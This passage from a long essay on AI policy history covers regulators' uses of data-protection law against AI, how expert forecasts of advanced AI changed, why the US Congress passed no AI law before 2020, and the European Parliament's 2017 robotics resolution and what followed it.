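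Other parts of existing law did affect training when it involved personal data. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining a dataset of faces, including theirs, that IBM had assembled to make facial recognition less biased. A federal judge ruled for the companies in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not occurred mainly in Illinois. The FTC was more successful against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. It accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition, and a 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built with their photographs. The FTC relied on a power over deceptive business practices that Congress granted in 1938. Facebook, by contrast, deleted its users' face data after the Illinois settlement but kept the underlying recognition software.

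One regulator even used data protection law against a general-purpose model. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It objected, among other things, that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the system. OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks, and restored the service after publishing more information and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

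So some existing law could restrict a powerful model. But the Italian regulator dealt with privacy, inaccurate statements about people and access by children. It had no authority to ask whether the model could help someone write malicious software, or whether people could control its successors. A developer that handled personal data properly could have trained and released a model of any capability. None of these laws required the kind of safety tests Tutt wanted, or the capability demonstrations Altman had suggested in 2015.

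OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early large language model, illustrates the gap in existing law. The company announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. OpenAI assessed the danger and set the release schedule itself, and it did not need any regulator's permission.

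## Could officials have foreseen today's systems?

Whether governments were wrong to leave decisions like the release of GPT-2 to OpenAI depends partly on what officials could have known about how such models would develop. People who think officials ignored clear warnings believe they could have foreseen the general direction of AI, which defenders of waiting dispute. The argument from existing law depends much less on prediction, since French legislators could protect a loan applicant in 1978 without knowing anything about AI in 2026.

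The two sides often mean different things by foresight. An official might have foreseen that very powerful AI was possible, when it would come, or what form it would take, without foreseeing the other two. Wiener expected machines to act faster than people could correct them, but he gave no date and did not foresee that such a machine might learn by predicting text.

How much a regulator needs to know depends on the rule. Altman's 2015 proposal to make companies demonstrate their systems only required a government to believe that dangerous AI was possible. A compulsory safety test requires some knowledge of what form AI will take, because someone has to decide what to test. The European Commission lacked that knowledge in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act without defining general-purpose AI. Knowing when the danger will arrive matters most for burdensome rules. A ban on a line of research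 imposes a burden every year, so it is much harder to defend if the danger is a century away than if it is ten years away.

### What experts expected

Specialists had taken the possibility seriously for decades. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked some of them about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

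At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, attendees disagreed about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41% thought it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% thought it would never happen.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people when they thought machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, excluding respondents who answered "never" (4% for the 50% likelihood and 16.5% for the 90% likelihood).

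Only 170 of the 549 people invited to take the survey replied, and 72 of them had attended conferences on building general AI, so the respondents were probably more optimistic than the field as a whole. The 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of human-level AI, compared with 2040 for all respondents. White House officials cited the 2040 figure in their 2016 report.

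Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a more representative sample for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They also used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines had to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this within nine years, or by about 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

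But the answers depended heavily on the wording. A smaller group answered a nearly identical question about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast put even odds 122 years away. Forecasts also varied by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in 74. An official could have used this survey to support almost any date from the 2040s to the 2130s.

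White House officials did not have these results when they published their report in October 2016. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In a footnote, they said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The earliest date was only 14 years off, so it hardly supported the claim in the main text. The officials seem to have discounted the early dates because AI researchers had often been too optimistic.

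### How the forecasts moved

Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date for even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which covered 2,778 researchers. The forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI released GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3, in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

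Surveys of machine-learning researchers are the best evidence in defence of the officials. If the researchers did not change their forecast dates after GPT-3, it is hard to blame civil servants for not changing theirs. But the surveys are a crude measure, because the answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

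AI has since advanced quickly. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By November METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

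That estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to move its predicted dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace the world's best human AI researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2016, respondents to Grace's survey thought automating an AI researcher's job would take 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied.

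The group has predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI became superhuman in 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their old one had. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Then in November METR's figures implied a speed-up that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance.

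Other experts expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that general AI existed, meaning an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work. The median answer was 2050. The same panel expected AI to handle tasks about 3.4 hours long by the end of 2026, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed. Ten years after the White House footnote, expert dates still range from next year to the middle of the century or later.

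### The technical signs

Three results before 2020 now look like signs of what was coming. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program loosely modelled on a web of brain cells that learns from examples, in an image recognition contest. It made far fewer errors than any rival. The best error rate in the contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people.

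The White House officials knew these figures and wrote that the pace had surprised AI experts. They correctly attributed it to more data, better learning methods and more powerful computers. But they called it "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from success at one task to much broader abilities. Each use of AI seemed to them to need its own methods, which had made it infeasible to turn a narrow solution into a general one.

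Many researchers made the same mistake about what form AI would take. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines and let them choose several. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, though companies later built general-purpose models mainly by combining these three. About a third of respondents chose methods that were still unknown.

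In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. South Korea's government responded within days by announcing a large fund for AI research. Machine-learning researchers were more reserved. In Grace's survey, which began less than two months after the match, respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000. They thought it would take almost 18 years for a program to beat the best players with only as much practice as a person gets.

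Officials could reasonably have seen AlphaGo as proof that machines still learned very inefficiently. Language models are inefficient in the same way, because they train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This inefficiency mattered less than many researchers had assumed, since companies could collect the text and pay for the computers.

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They thought it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day. An official could have followed this trend without any theory of intelligence, although nobody could be sure in 2018 that more computing power would keep producing better systems.

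GPT-2 was the clearest sign of the form AI would take. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the web, yet it could answer some questions, summarise articles and translate a little. This was direct evidence against the idea that every task needed its own methods. OpenAI went on to build a version more than 100 times larger. Other researchers thought the company was exaggerating GPT-2's dangers to get publicity.

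In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, predicted the next few years fairly well in a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but OpenAI was also impressed enough to hire Kokotajlo. An attentive official might have reached a similar view after GPT-3 in 2020, or possibly after GPT-2. It is much harder to see how anyone could have done so in 2017, when Musk spoke to the governors.

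### Forecasts that failed

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also gave some groups an ending, different for each group. These people generally rated the ending they had read as more likely than people who had read no ending did, even when he asked them to ignore it.

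A list of the signs before 2020 can lead to the same error, because it leaves out the signs that led nowhere. The White House officials considered the win by IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show "Jeopardy!" a significant breakthrough, and IBM's chief executive said she was betting the company on such technology. Watson's medical products disappointed, and IBM agreed to sell much of that business in 2022. In 2016 an official had no obvious way to tell that AlphaGo was a better guide to the future than Watson.

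Confident forecasts also had a poor record. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Hinton, whose work on neural networks had started the boom, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. An official who heard his warning to the governors in the summer of 2017 had some reason to distrust his timelines.

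More recent predictions have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts as settled, and only one came true. The four failures include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects high-profile predictions and counts near misses as misses. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Things they expected in six months took between six and 18. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most.

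The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected some advances too early and others too late. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but none could by then. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They also thought AI would need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In 2025, a Google system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest for school pupils.

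### Did uncertain dates justify waiting?

A defender of waiting can argue that forecasts this unreliable should not guide policy. If experts cannot choose between 2030 and 2200, and give very different answers when someone rephrases the question, an official who acts on their median date is acting on noise. This argument works against rules that require large sacrifices. Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research could have forfeited a century of benefits to avoid a danger that might never have come.

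But the wide range of forecast dates included early ones. Grace's respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would surpass people at every task within nine years, and most people would take some precautions against a 10% chance of something that important.

Suppose a government had set up a monitoring office for $20 million a year, or $180 million over those nine years. If the office was useful only in the one case in ten where such machines arrived in that time, its warnings would have had to be worth more than $1.8 billion in that case to justify the expense, which is very little compared with what was at stake. An approval system that cost the economy $20 billion a year would have had to be worth more than $1.8 trillion in the same case, and its supporters would have needed a good reason to think it would work. The uncertainty therefore supports monitoring much better than it supports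 either strict rules or doing nothing.

Officials could also have planned without predicting when advanced AI would arrive. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence might arrive this century and ask what good policy would then require. One of their worries is that developers will skip safety tests in a race to get there first. Officials could have anticipated that risk without knowing how the machines would work. The three acknowledge that their criteria need further work before they can become concrete policies.

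One of the milestones in the 2016 White House report was a system that learns one language task and then quickly picks up others, and in February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 came close to it. This answers the obvious objection to monitoring, that officials would not have known what to look for. GPT-2 was reason enough for the government to visit OpenAI, and an official with the power to demand a demonstration could have asked what the company's larger models could do, without having to predict ChatGPT.

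## Why Congress passed no AI regulation before 2020

In 2019 no American official had clear power to demand such a demonstration, and Congress never voted on whether to create that power. The AI bill that came closest to becoming law concerned driverless cars and would have removed about as many restrictions as it added. A bill to make companies check their software for bias had no Republican sponsors, and a bill that would only have set up an advisory committee died without a vote.

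### The office Congress closed in 1995

Congress used to have its own experts on new technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many members felt outmatched by the president's experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and could subpoena witnesses and documents. Its staff investigated questions that came mostly from committee chairs, and set out the possible policies without recommending one.

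OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, a few of which dealt with AI. *Information Technology R&D* (1985) warned that people often exaggerated what AI could do, and that the field had gone through several waves of optimism and disappointment. It mentioned that machines might replace skilled workers, and asked how much responsibility scientists bore for the social effects of their inventions. But it said far more about research funding and the shortage of trained researchers.

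The office probably had more influence on the law of computerised records. In 1986 its staff concluded that federal agencies' use of computers had eroded the protections of the 1974 Privacy Act. Agencies audited only about 13% of their record systems for accuracy and completeness. The staff suggested controls on comparing databases, and their advice may have helped Congress pass a narrow law on the practice two years later. They also suggested a data protection board, but Congress never created one.

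In 1995 a new Republican majority ended OTA's funding. The party had promised to shrink the government, and its leaders argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could probably take over many of the office's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. OTA had about 200 staff and cost $22 million a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Critics also complained that its reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, partly because its staff had doubted that President Reagan's missile defence plan would work. Ron Packard, the Republican who led the case for closing it, conceded that the office had done a good job.

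Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could have revived OTA just by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final budget included none of it.

The loss of OTA explains only a little of what followed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, including one on AI in March 2018. Members could therefore still learn about AI, but they no longer had a large permanent staff to help them or a board that could demand companies' documents. Both would have been useful when OpenAI announced GPT-2. However, the recorded disputes over the car bill were mainly about safety, state powers and the right to sue, and a technical report could have settled only part of them.

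### Committees, hearings and a commission

The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced on 12 December 2017, was the most modest of the main bills. Democrat Maria Cantwell led it in the Senate with Republican Todd Young and Democrat Ed Markey. Democrat John Delaney and Republican Pete Olson led it in the House. *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), from Cantwell's office, presented the bill as a way to encourage AI.

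The *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (U.S. Congress, 2017) would have required the secretary of commerce to appoint a committee with 19 voting members: six from industry, six from civil society, five from research and two from labour groups. The committee would have advised on narrow and general AI, including whether AI was outpacing consumer protection laws (the pacing problem). It could have held hearings but not issued subpoenas, and the bill put no duties on companies.

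The committee would have had 540 days to report, so if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the report would have been due in June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. That would have been a good time for Congress to receive advice on general AI, though the committee might not have noticed GPT-2's importance.

The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017 never became law. The House version had eight cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and was referred to six committees. ProPublica's page on the bill lists no House action after May 2018 and no Senate action after the first day. Nobody seems to have recorded a reason. The R Street Institute thought the bill was gaining support but had doubts about the committee it proposed (*Washington's growing AI anxiety*). Another Democratic senator, Brian Schatz, was planning a rival bill to create an independent commission,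 according to EPIC's *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress* (2017). The bill's failure may need no special explanation, because only about 3% of the measures introduced in that Congress became law.

Between February and April 2018, a House subcommittee led by Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, its senior Democrat, held three hearings on AI. One witness was Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he asked the government to help develop ethical norms for AI, pay for more doctoral students, retrain workers and measure AI's progress. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology might lead the measurement and Congress might revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

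Clark did not ask for binding rules on developers. He said that research exposing bias in AI had usually led companies to fix their systems "without the need for hard laws". The usual controls also seemed to him poorly suited to software that spread easily, ran on ordinary computers and had developers all over the world. He saw norms partly as preparation for law, because a community that had agreed on good conduct would be easier to regulate. Acting early on norms would also help the government avoid "reactive regulation", the outcome Musk had warned the governors about.

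OpenAI's witness in 2018 complained that companies kept the performance of their driverless cars secret, but he did not ask Congress to make them disclose it. Three years earlier, by contrast, OpenAI co-founder Altman had wanted a regulator to see what AI companies could do. A member of Congress who relied on the 2018 testimony would have concluded that OpenAI wanted research money and better statistics.

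At least one witness had proposed a binding rule outside the hearings. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and testified in February, had argued in the New York Times in 2017 that the law should require AI systems to disclose that they are not human. But this rule would have governed how people used AI, not how companies developed it. In their conclusions, published in September 2018, Hurd and Kelly called for more research funding and said people should agree on how to measure the safety of AI products before the government wrote new regulations.

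Congress did create an advisory body in August 2018, when the annual defence act established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission had 15 members and chose Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chairman. Its task was to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. The act's five definitions of AI closely resemble those in the FUTURE bill, so at least that part of the bill became law. In its final report in March 2021, the commission proposed doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

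Congress also funded AI research through the budgets of agencies such as the National Science Foundation. In December 2019 it used the next defence act to order intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of faked videos. All these measures gave work or money to the government and its researchers but placed no requirements on private developers.

### The driverless car bills

The SELF DRIVE Act was the only major AI bill to pass either chamber. Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced it in the House, and Jan Schakowsky was its lead Democratic sponsor. A House committee approved it unanimously in July 2017, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 6 September.

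The bill would have created some legally binding requirements. It would have given the Department of Transportation two years to issue a rule requiring manufacturers to show how they were making their automated cars safe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*. Manufacturers would also have had to write cybersecurity and privacy plans before selling the cars. But the department could not have made manufacturers wait for it to review the safety documents before putting cars on the road.

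The bill would have loosened regulation in other respects. It would have raised the limit on exemptions from federal safety standards in stages, from 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer to 100,000. It would also have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design, construction or performance of automated cars unless those rules were identical to federal ones. By then, 22 states had passed laws on such vehicles.

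Companies would have had to report crashes involving exempted cars, and those reports would have supplied some of the evidence missing in 2016. In 2021, the highway-safety agency used powers it already had to order companies to report crashes of automated cars, so it had not needed to wait for Congress.

The Senate's version was the AV START Act, which John Thune, a Republican, sponsored with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. A committee approved it without opposition in October 2017. It would have required safety reports on nine topics but, unlike the House bill, no reports of crashes involving exempted cars.

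Some senators already objected to overriding state rules. In December 2017 Dianne Feinstein of California said she was strongly opposed because she did not want untested vehicles on the freeways, according to Reason. In March 2018 she and four other Democrats wrote to Thune asking for changes on state powers, safety, cybersecurity and privacy. On 18 March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its automated system and backup driver both failed to avoid the collision. Five days later a Tesla driver died in California while using automated controls. In May the Congressional Research Service reported that such developments had delayed the bill.

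The Senate majority leader would not bring most bills to the floor unless every senator agreed to limit debate (Eno Center for Transportation, *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns*, 2018). A few opponents could therefore hold up the bill, and its sponsors never got every senator to agree.

Trial lawyers also campaigned against the bill because they feared that manufacturers would use contracts to force people injured in crashes into private arbitration instead of court. On 3 December 2018 the sponsors released a draft that banned forced arbitration for deaths and injuries. The lawyers' association welcomed that section that day but opposed the draft later that week, saying that other changes would harm consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Richard Blumenthal, one of the five senators,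 told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that many provisions "still do not go far enough to protect American consumers". Schakowsky, who had sponsored the House bill, also rejected the draft.

The sponsors of the AV START bill could not get it into the 2018 year-end spending package. Safety groups celebrated the bill's failure in Consumer Reports' *Defective Driverless Car Legislation Fails to Advance* (2018) and promised to work for a better one in 2019. The Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018) reported that Thune thought his bill might still pass early in the new Congress. But members introduced no other comprehensive bill in that Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (2021).

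By blocking the bill, its opponents kept the states free to regulate, which may have been worth more than safety documents that the department could not use to delay a car. But they also lost the crash reports and compulsory cybersecurity plans that the bill would have required. People who say Congress should have passed an AI law in 2017 might not have wanted this one.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

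On 10 April 2019 the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the Democratic representative Yvette Clarke led it in the House. The law firm Jones Day's briefing *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called it the first attempt in Congress to regulate AI across industries. Its sponsors were responding to harm that had already occurred. Wyden's office (2019) cited an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women, and federal charges that Facebook had let advertisers discriminate in housing. The government had brought those charges under the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

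The bill would have required the FTC to write rules making companies assess their high-risk automated systems, including ones already in use. Wyden (2019) told the Senate that companies would have to examine the systems and their training data for problems with accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and correct any they found. The bill would have covered companies with revenue above $50 million a year, companies with data on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers. Companies could have kept the assessments secret.

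Wyden said that algorithms could decide whether Americans got a job or a mortgage, or even went to jail, but the bill would not have applied to courts or banks, because the FTC has no authority over them. It would probably not have covered GPT-2 either, since the model made no decisions about consumers. But it would have made many companies look for discrimination before anyone sued them, which older laws did not clearly require.

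The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) objected to the bill's exemption for small companies, arguing that they could do as much harm as large ones. The think tank preferred that Congress study the subject further, but suggested changes to the bill in case Congress went ahead with it. The objection is fair, but the exemption also answers the common complaint that regulation protects big companies from new competitors.

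Thirty-two Democrats and no Republicans backed the House bill, and its last recorded step was a referral to a subcommittee on 11 April, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*. The Senate took no action on Wyden's version after the day he introduced it, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*. Neither chamber debated the bill, so the record contains no official reason for its failure.

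### Which explanations have evidence?

Disagreement over what to regulate is the explanation best supported by evidence from the time. Members who all wanted a law on driverless cars could not agree on how much power to leave to the states or what to require of manufacturers. Similar disputes held up a federal privacy law. By the end of 2019, Cantwell and Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had written rival privacy proposals that differed on whether federal law should override state laws and whether people could sue companies that broke it. Both questions had also divided people over the AV START Act, so a general AI bill would very likely have faced them too.

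Partisan deadlock only partly explains why these bills failed. It made the Algorithmic Accountability Act hopeless in the Republican-controlled Senate. But the bill also never left its subcommittee in the House, which Democrats controlled in 2019, even though its sponsor, Clarke, was vice chair of the committee responsible for it. The FUTURE bill failed despite having Republican sponsors. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, written years later, observes that Congress has a history of getting stuck on privacy, social media and now AI. This describes the pattern fairly but does not identify a cause.

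There is good evidence of lobbying on the car bill. Carmakers and technology companies wanted it to pass, but trial lawyers and safety groups lobbied successfully against it. The evidence that companies blocked the other two bills is much weaker. Neither bill got far enough that opponents had to oppose it publicly, and quiet lobbying might have left no record.

Low public interest is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to demonstrate. R Street found that members of that Congress had already mentioned AI in bills and speeches more than ever before, and it worried about growing public anxiety. But these mentions don't show that legislators expected to lose votes by neglecting AI.

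The lack of a visible disaster is a weaker explanation, because the widely publicised Tempe death made a law less likely. Senators were considering a bill that would have put more automated cars on the road, and the death gave them a reason to stop it. The leak of Facebook users' data in 2018 led to hearings but no general privacy law. A disaster can increase demand for legislation, but members still have to agree on a bill.

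Competition with China and other countries shaped what Congress passed. The national security commission was supposed to keep the United States ahead, and the FUTURE bill's sponsors put global competitiveness first among the committee's priorities. There is much less evidence that competition stopped any of the three bills. The senators who blocked the car bill cited safety and state powers.

Congress could probably have created a civilian advisory committee on AI, since it set up a similar commission for defence within eight months of the FUTURE bill. That commission was easier to create because it was part of an annual defence act that Congress almost always passes. It would have been much harder to require AI developers to show the government what their most advanced systems could do. None of the main bills proposed this, and even OpenAI did not ask Congress for it in 2018.

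## What the European Parliament asked for in 2017 and what became law

On 16 February 2017, before either chamber of the US Congress had voted on a major AI bill, the European Parliament asked for a law on robots and AI. The EU's AI Act entered into force almost seven and a half years later, on 1 August 2024, and differs greatly from the law Parliament requested. Europe is still the best test of what an early start achieves, because its legislators raised the subject early and a law eventually passed.

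### The 2017 resolution

In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on the legal questions it expected robots and AI to raise "in the next 10 to 15 years". It wanted to begin with civil liability, the rules on who pays for damage. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, drafted the request for Parliament's legal affairs committee.

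Under a 1985 EU directive, people injured by a product had to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Suppose a care robot learns from the residents of a nursing home and, after a year, drops one of them. The manufacturer can say the robot worked properly when it left the factory, the home can say its staff followed the manual, and nobody may be able to show why the robot let go. Members of the European Parliament thought the existing rules would fail in such cases.

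Members of the European Parliament left the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability for harm caused by robots. Under strict liability, an injured person would have to prove only the injury and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, the person best able to reduce the risk would pay. Either way, members wanted compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, as for cars, and a fund to compensate people when no insurance applied.

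Parliament also wanted an EU register of advanced robots, and asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. The agency's technical and ethical experts would monitor uses of robots and recommend rules. Advanced robots would carry a "black box" that recorded what they did and why. A voluntary code of conduct would guide robotics engineers, and under a model licence, designers would build in kill switches and make robots recognisable as robots.

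Members asked the Commission to study several options, the most famous of which was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The law already treats companies as persons that can own money and be sued. An electronic person could work similarly, with a fund in its name from which victims would claim. In the same resolution, members said that for the time being a human had to be responsible.

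Most of the text dealt with physical machines, such as driverless cars, drones and surgical robots. Members' definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", which would exclude a chatbot. A few passages were broader. Members wanted people to keep control of intelligent machines at all times, and thought it should always be possible to explain an important decision made with AI. They also mentioned that AI might eventually surpass human intellect, but proposed only research and public debate in response.

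### Which vote count is right?

Parliament had to ask because, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. Parliament then amends and votes on them together with the Council, which represents national governments. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament request a proposal. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons, as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* explained at the time.

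The result was 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, as reported by EU Reporter and confirmed by the vote table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017). The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official online summary, instead gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Those figures come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage about existing liability rules.

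A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, including those who are absent or abstain. Parliament had 751 seats, so Delvaux needed 376 votes and got 396. Members also voted 313 to 285 against deleting the passage about electronic persons.

Members of the European Parliament voted 328 to 286 to reject a call for a debate on new models of employment, including a possible basic income. Delvaux complained that the parties on the right had ignored citizens' worries about jobs.

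### The Commission's reply

The European Parliament's transcript, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), shows that opponents of strong regulation had made their case in the chamber the day before. Michał Boni, speaking for the civil liberties committee, said it was "not the time for strong regulation" and preferred soft law, although he also wanted a way to register and monitor all AI. Dita Charanzová called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, later Estonia's prime minister, objected that people would become passive if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or their manufacturers.

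Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, thanked Delvaux but promised little. He pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and personal data already applied to robots. The Commission was reviewing the 1985 liability directive and consulting companies and others on autonomous systems. He said Parliament's ideas would need broader consultation and "in-depth analysis" before anyone could decide whether new legislation was necessary.

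This answer combined two of the positions described earlier, that existing law already covered AI and that officials should study it before regulating. It was reasonable on liability, where a hasty directive might have made things worse, but weaker on the agency, which could have done the studying. The Commission later sent a formal reply, listed in the resolution's file on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, but never proposed the directive on robots.

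### How electronic persons disappeared

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose electronic personhood. They thought its supporters overestimated even the most advanced robots and had taken too much from science fiction. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because a company has people who direct it and act for it, while an electronic person might not. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, argued that manufacturers would use the status to escape responsibility for their machines.

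Sharkey's objection seems right, because a fund and compulsory insurance can compensate a victim without making the robot a person. Personhood could mainly add a limit on what anyone else has to pay, and if the robot's fund were too small, the victim would bear the rest of the loss. The resolution had separately raised the idea of limiting the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund.

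The idea of giving AI systems legal personality had few defenders after that. In 2019 a group of liability experts advising the Commission found it unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm. In October 2020 Parliament again asked for a law on liability, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but this time it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

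### From a strategy to a draft law

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 was mainly a plan for investment. The Commission wanted public and private spending on AI in the EU to reach €20 billion over the three years to 2020. It promised ethics guidelines and guidance on interpreting the liability directive, but no new rules on AI.

The Commission changed course after von der Leyen promised legislation. Its White Paper of 19 February 2020 focused on uses of AI rather than robots. An application would generally count as high-risk if both the sector, such as health care or transport, and the use were risky. Hospital appointment software, for example, would normally be exempt. Developers of high-risk systems would have to show, before selling them, that they met standards for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

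An earlier draft, leaked in January 2020, mentioned a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. The published version called only for a debate on the subject.

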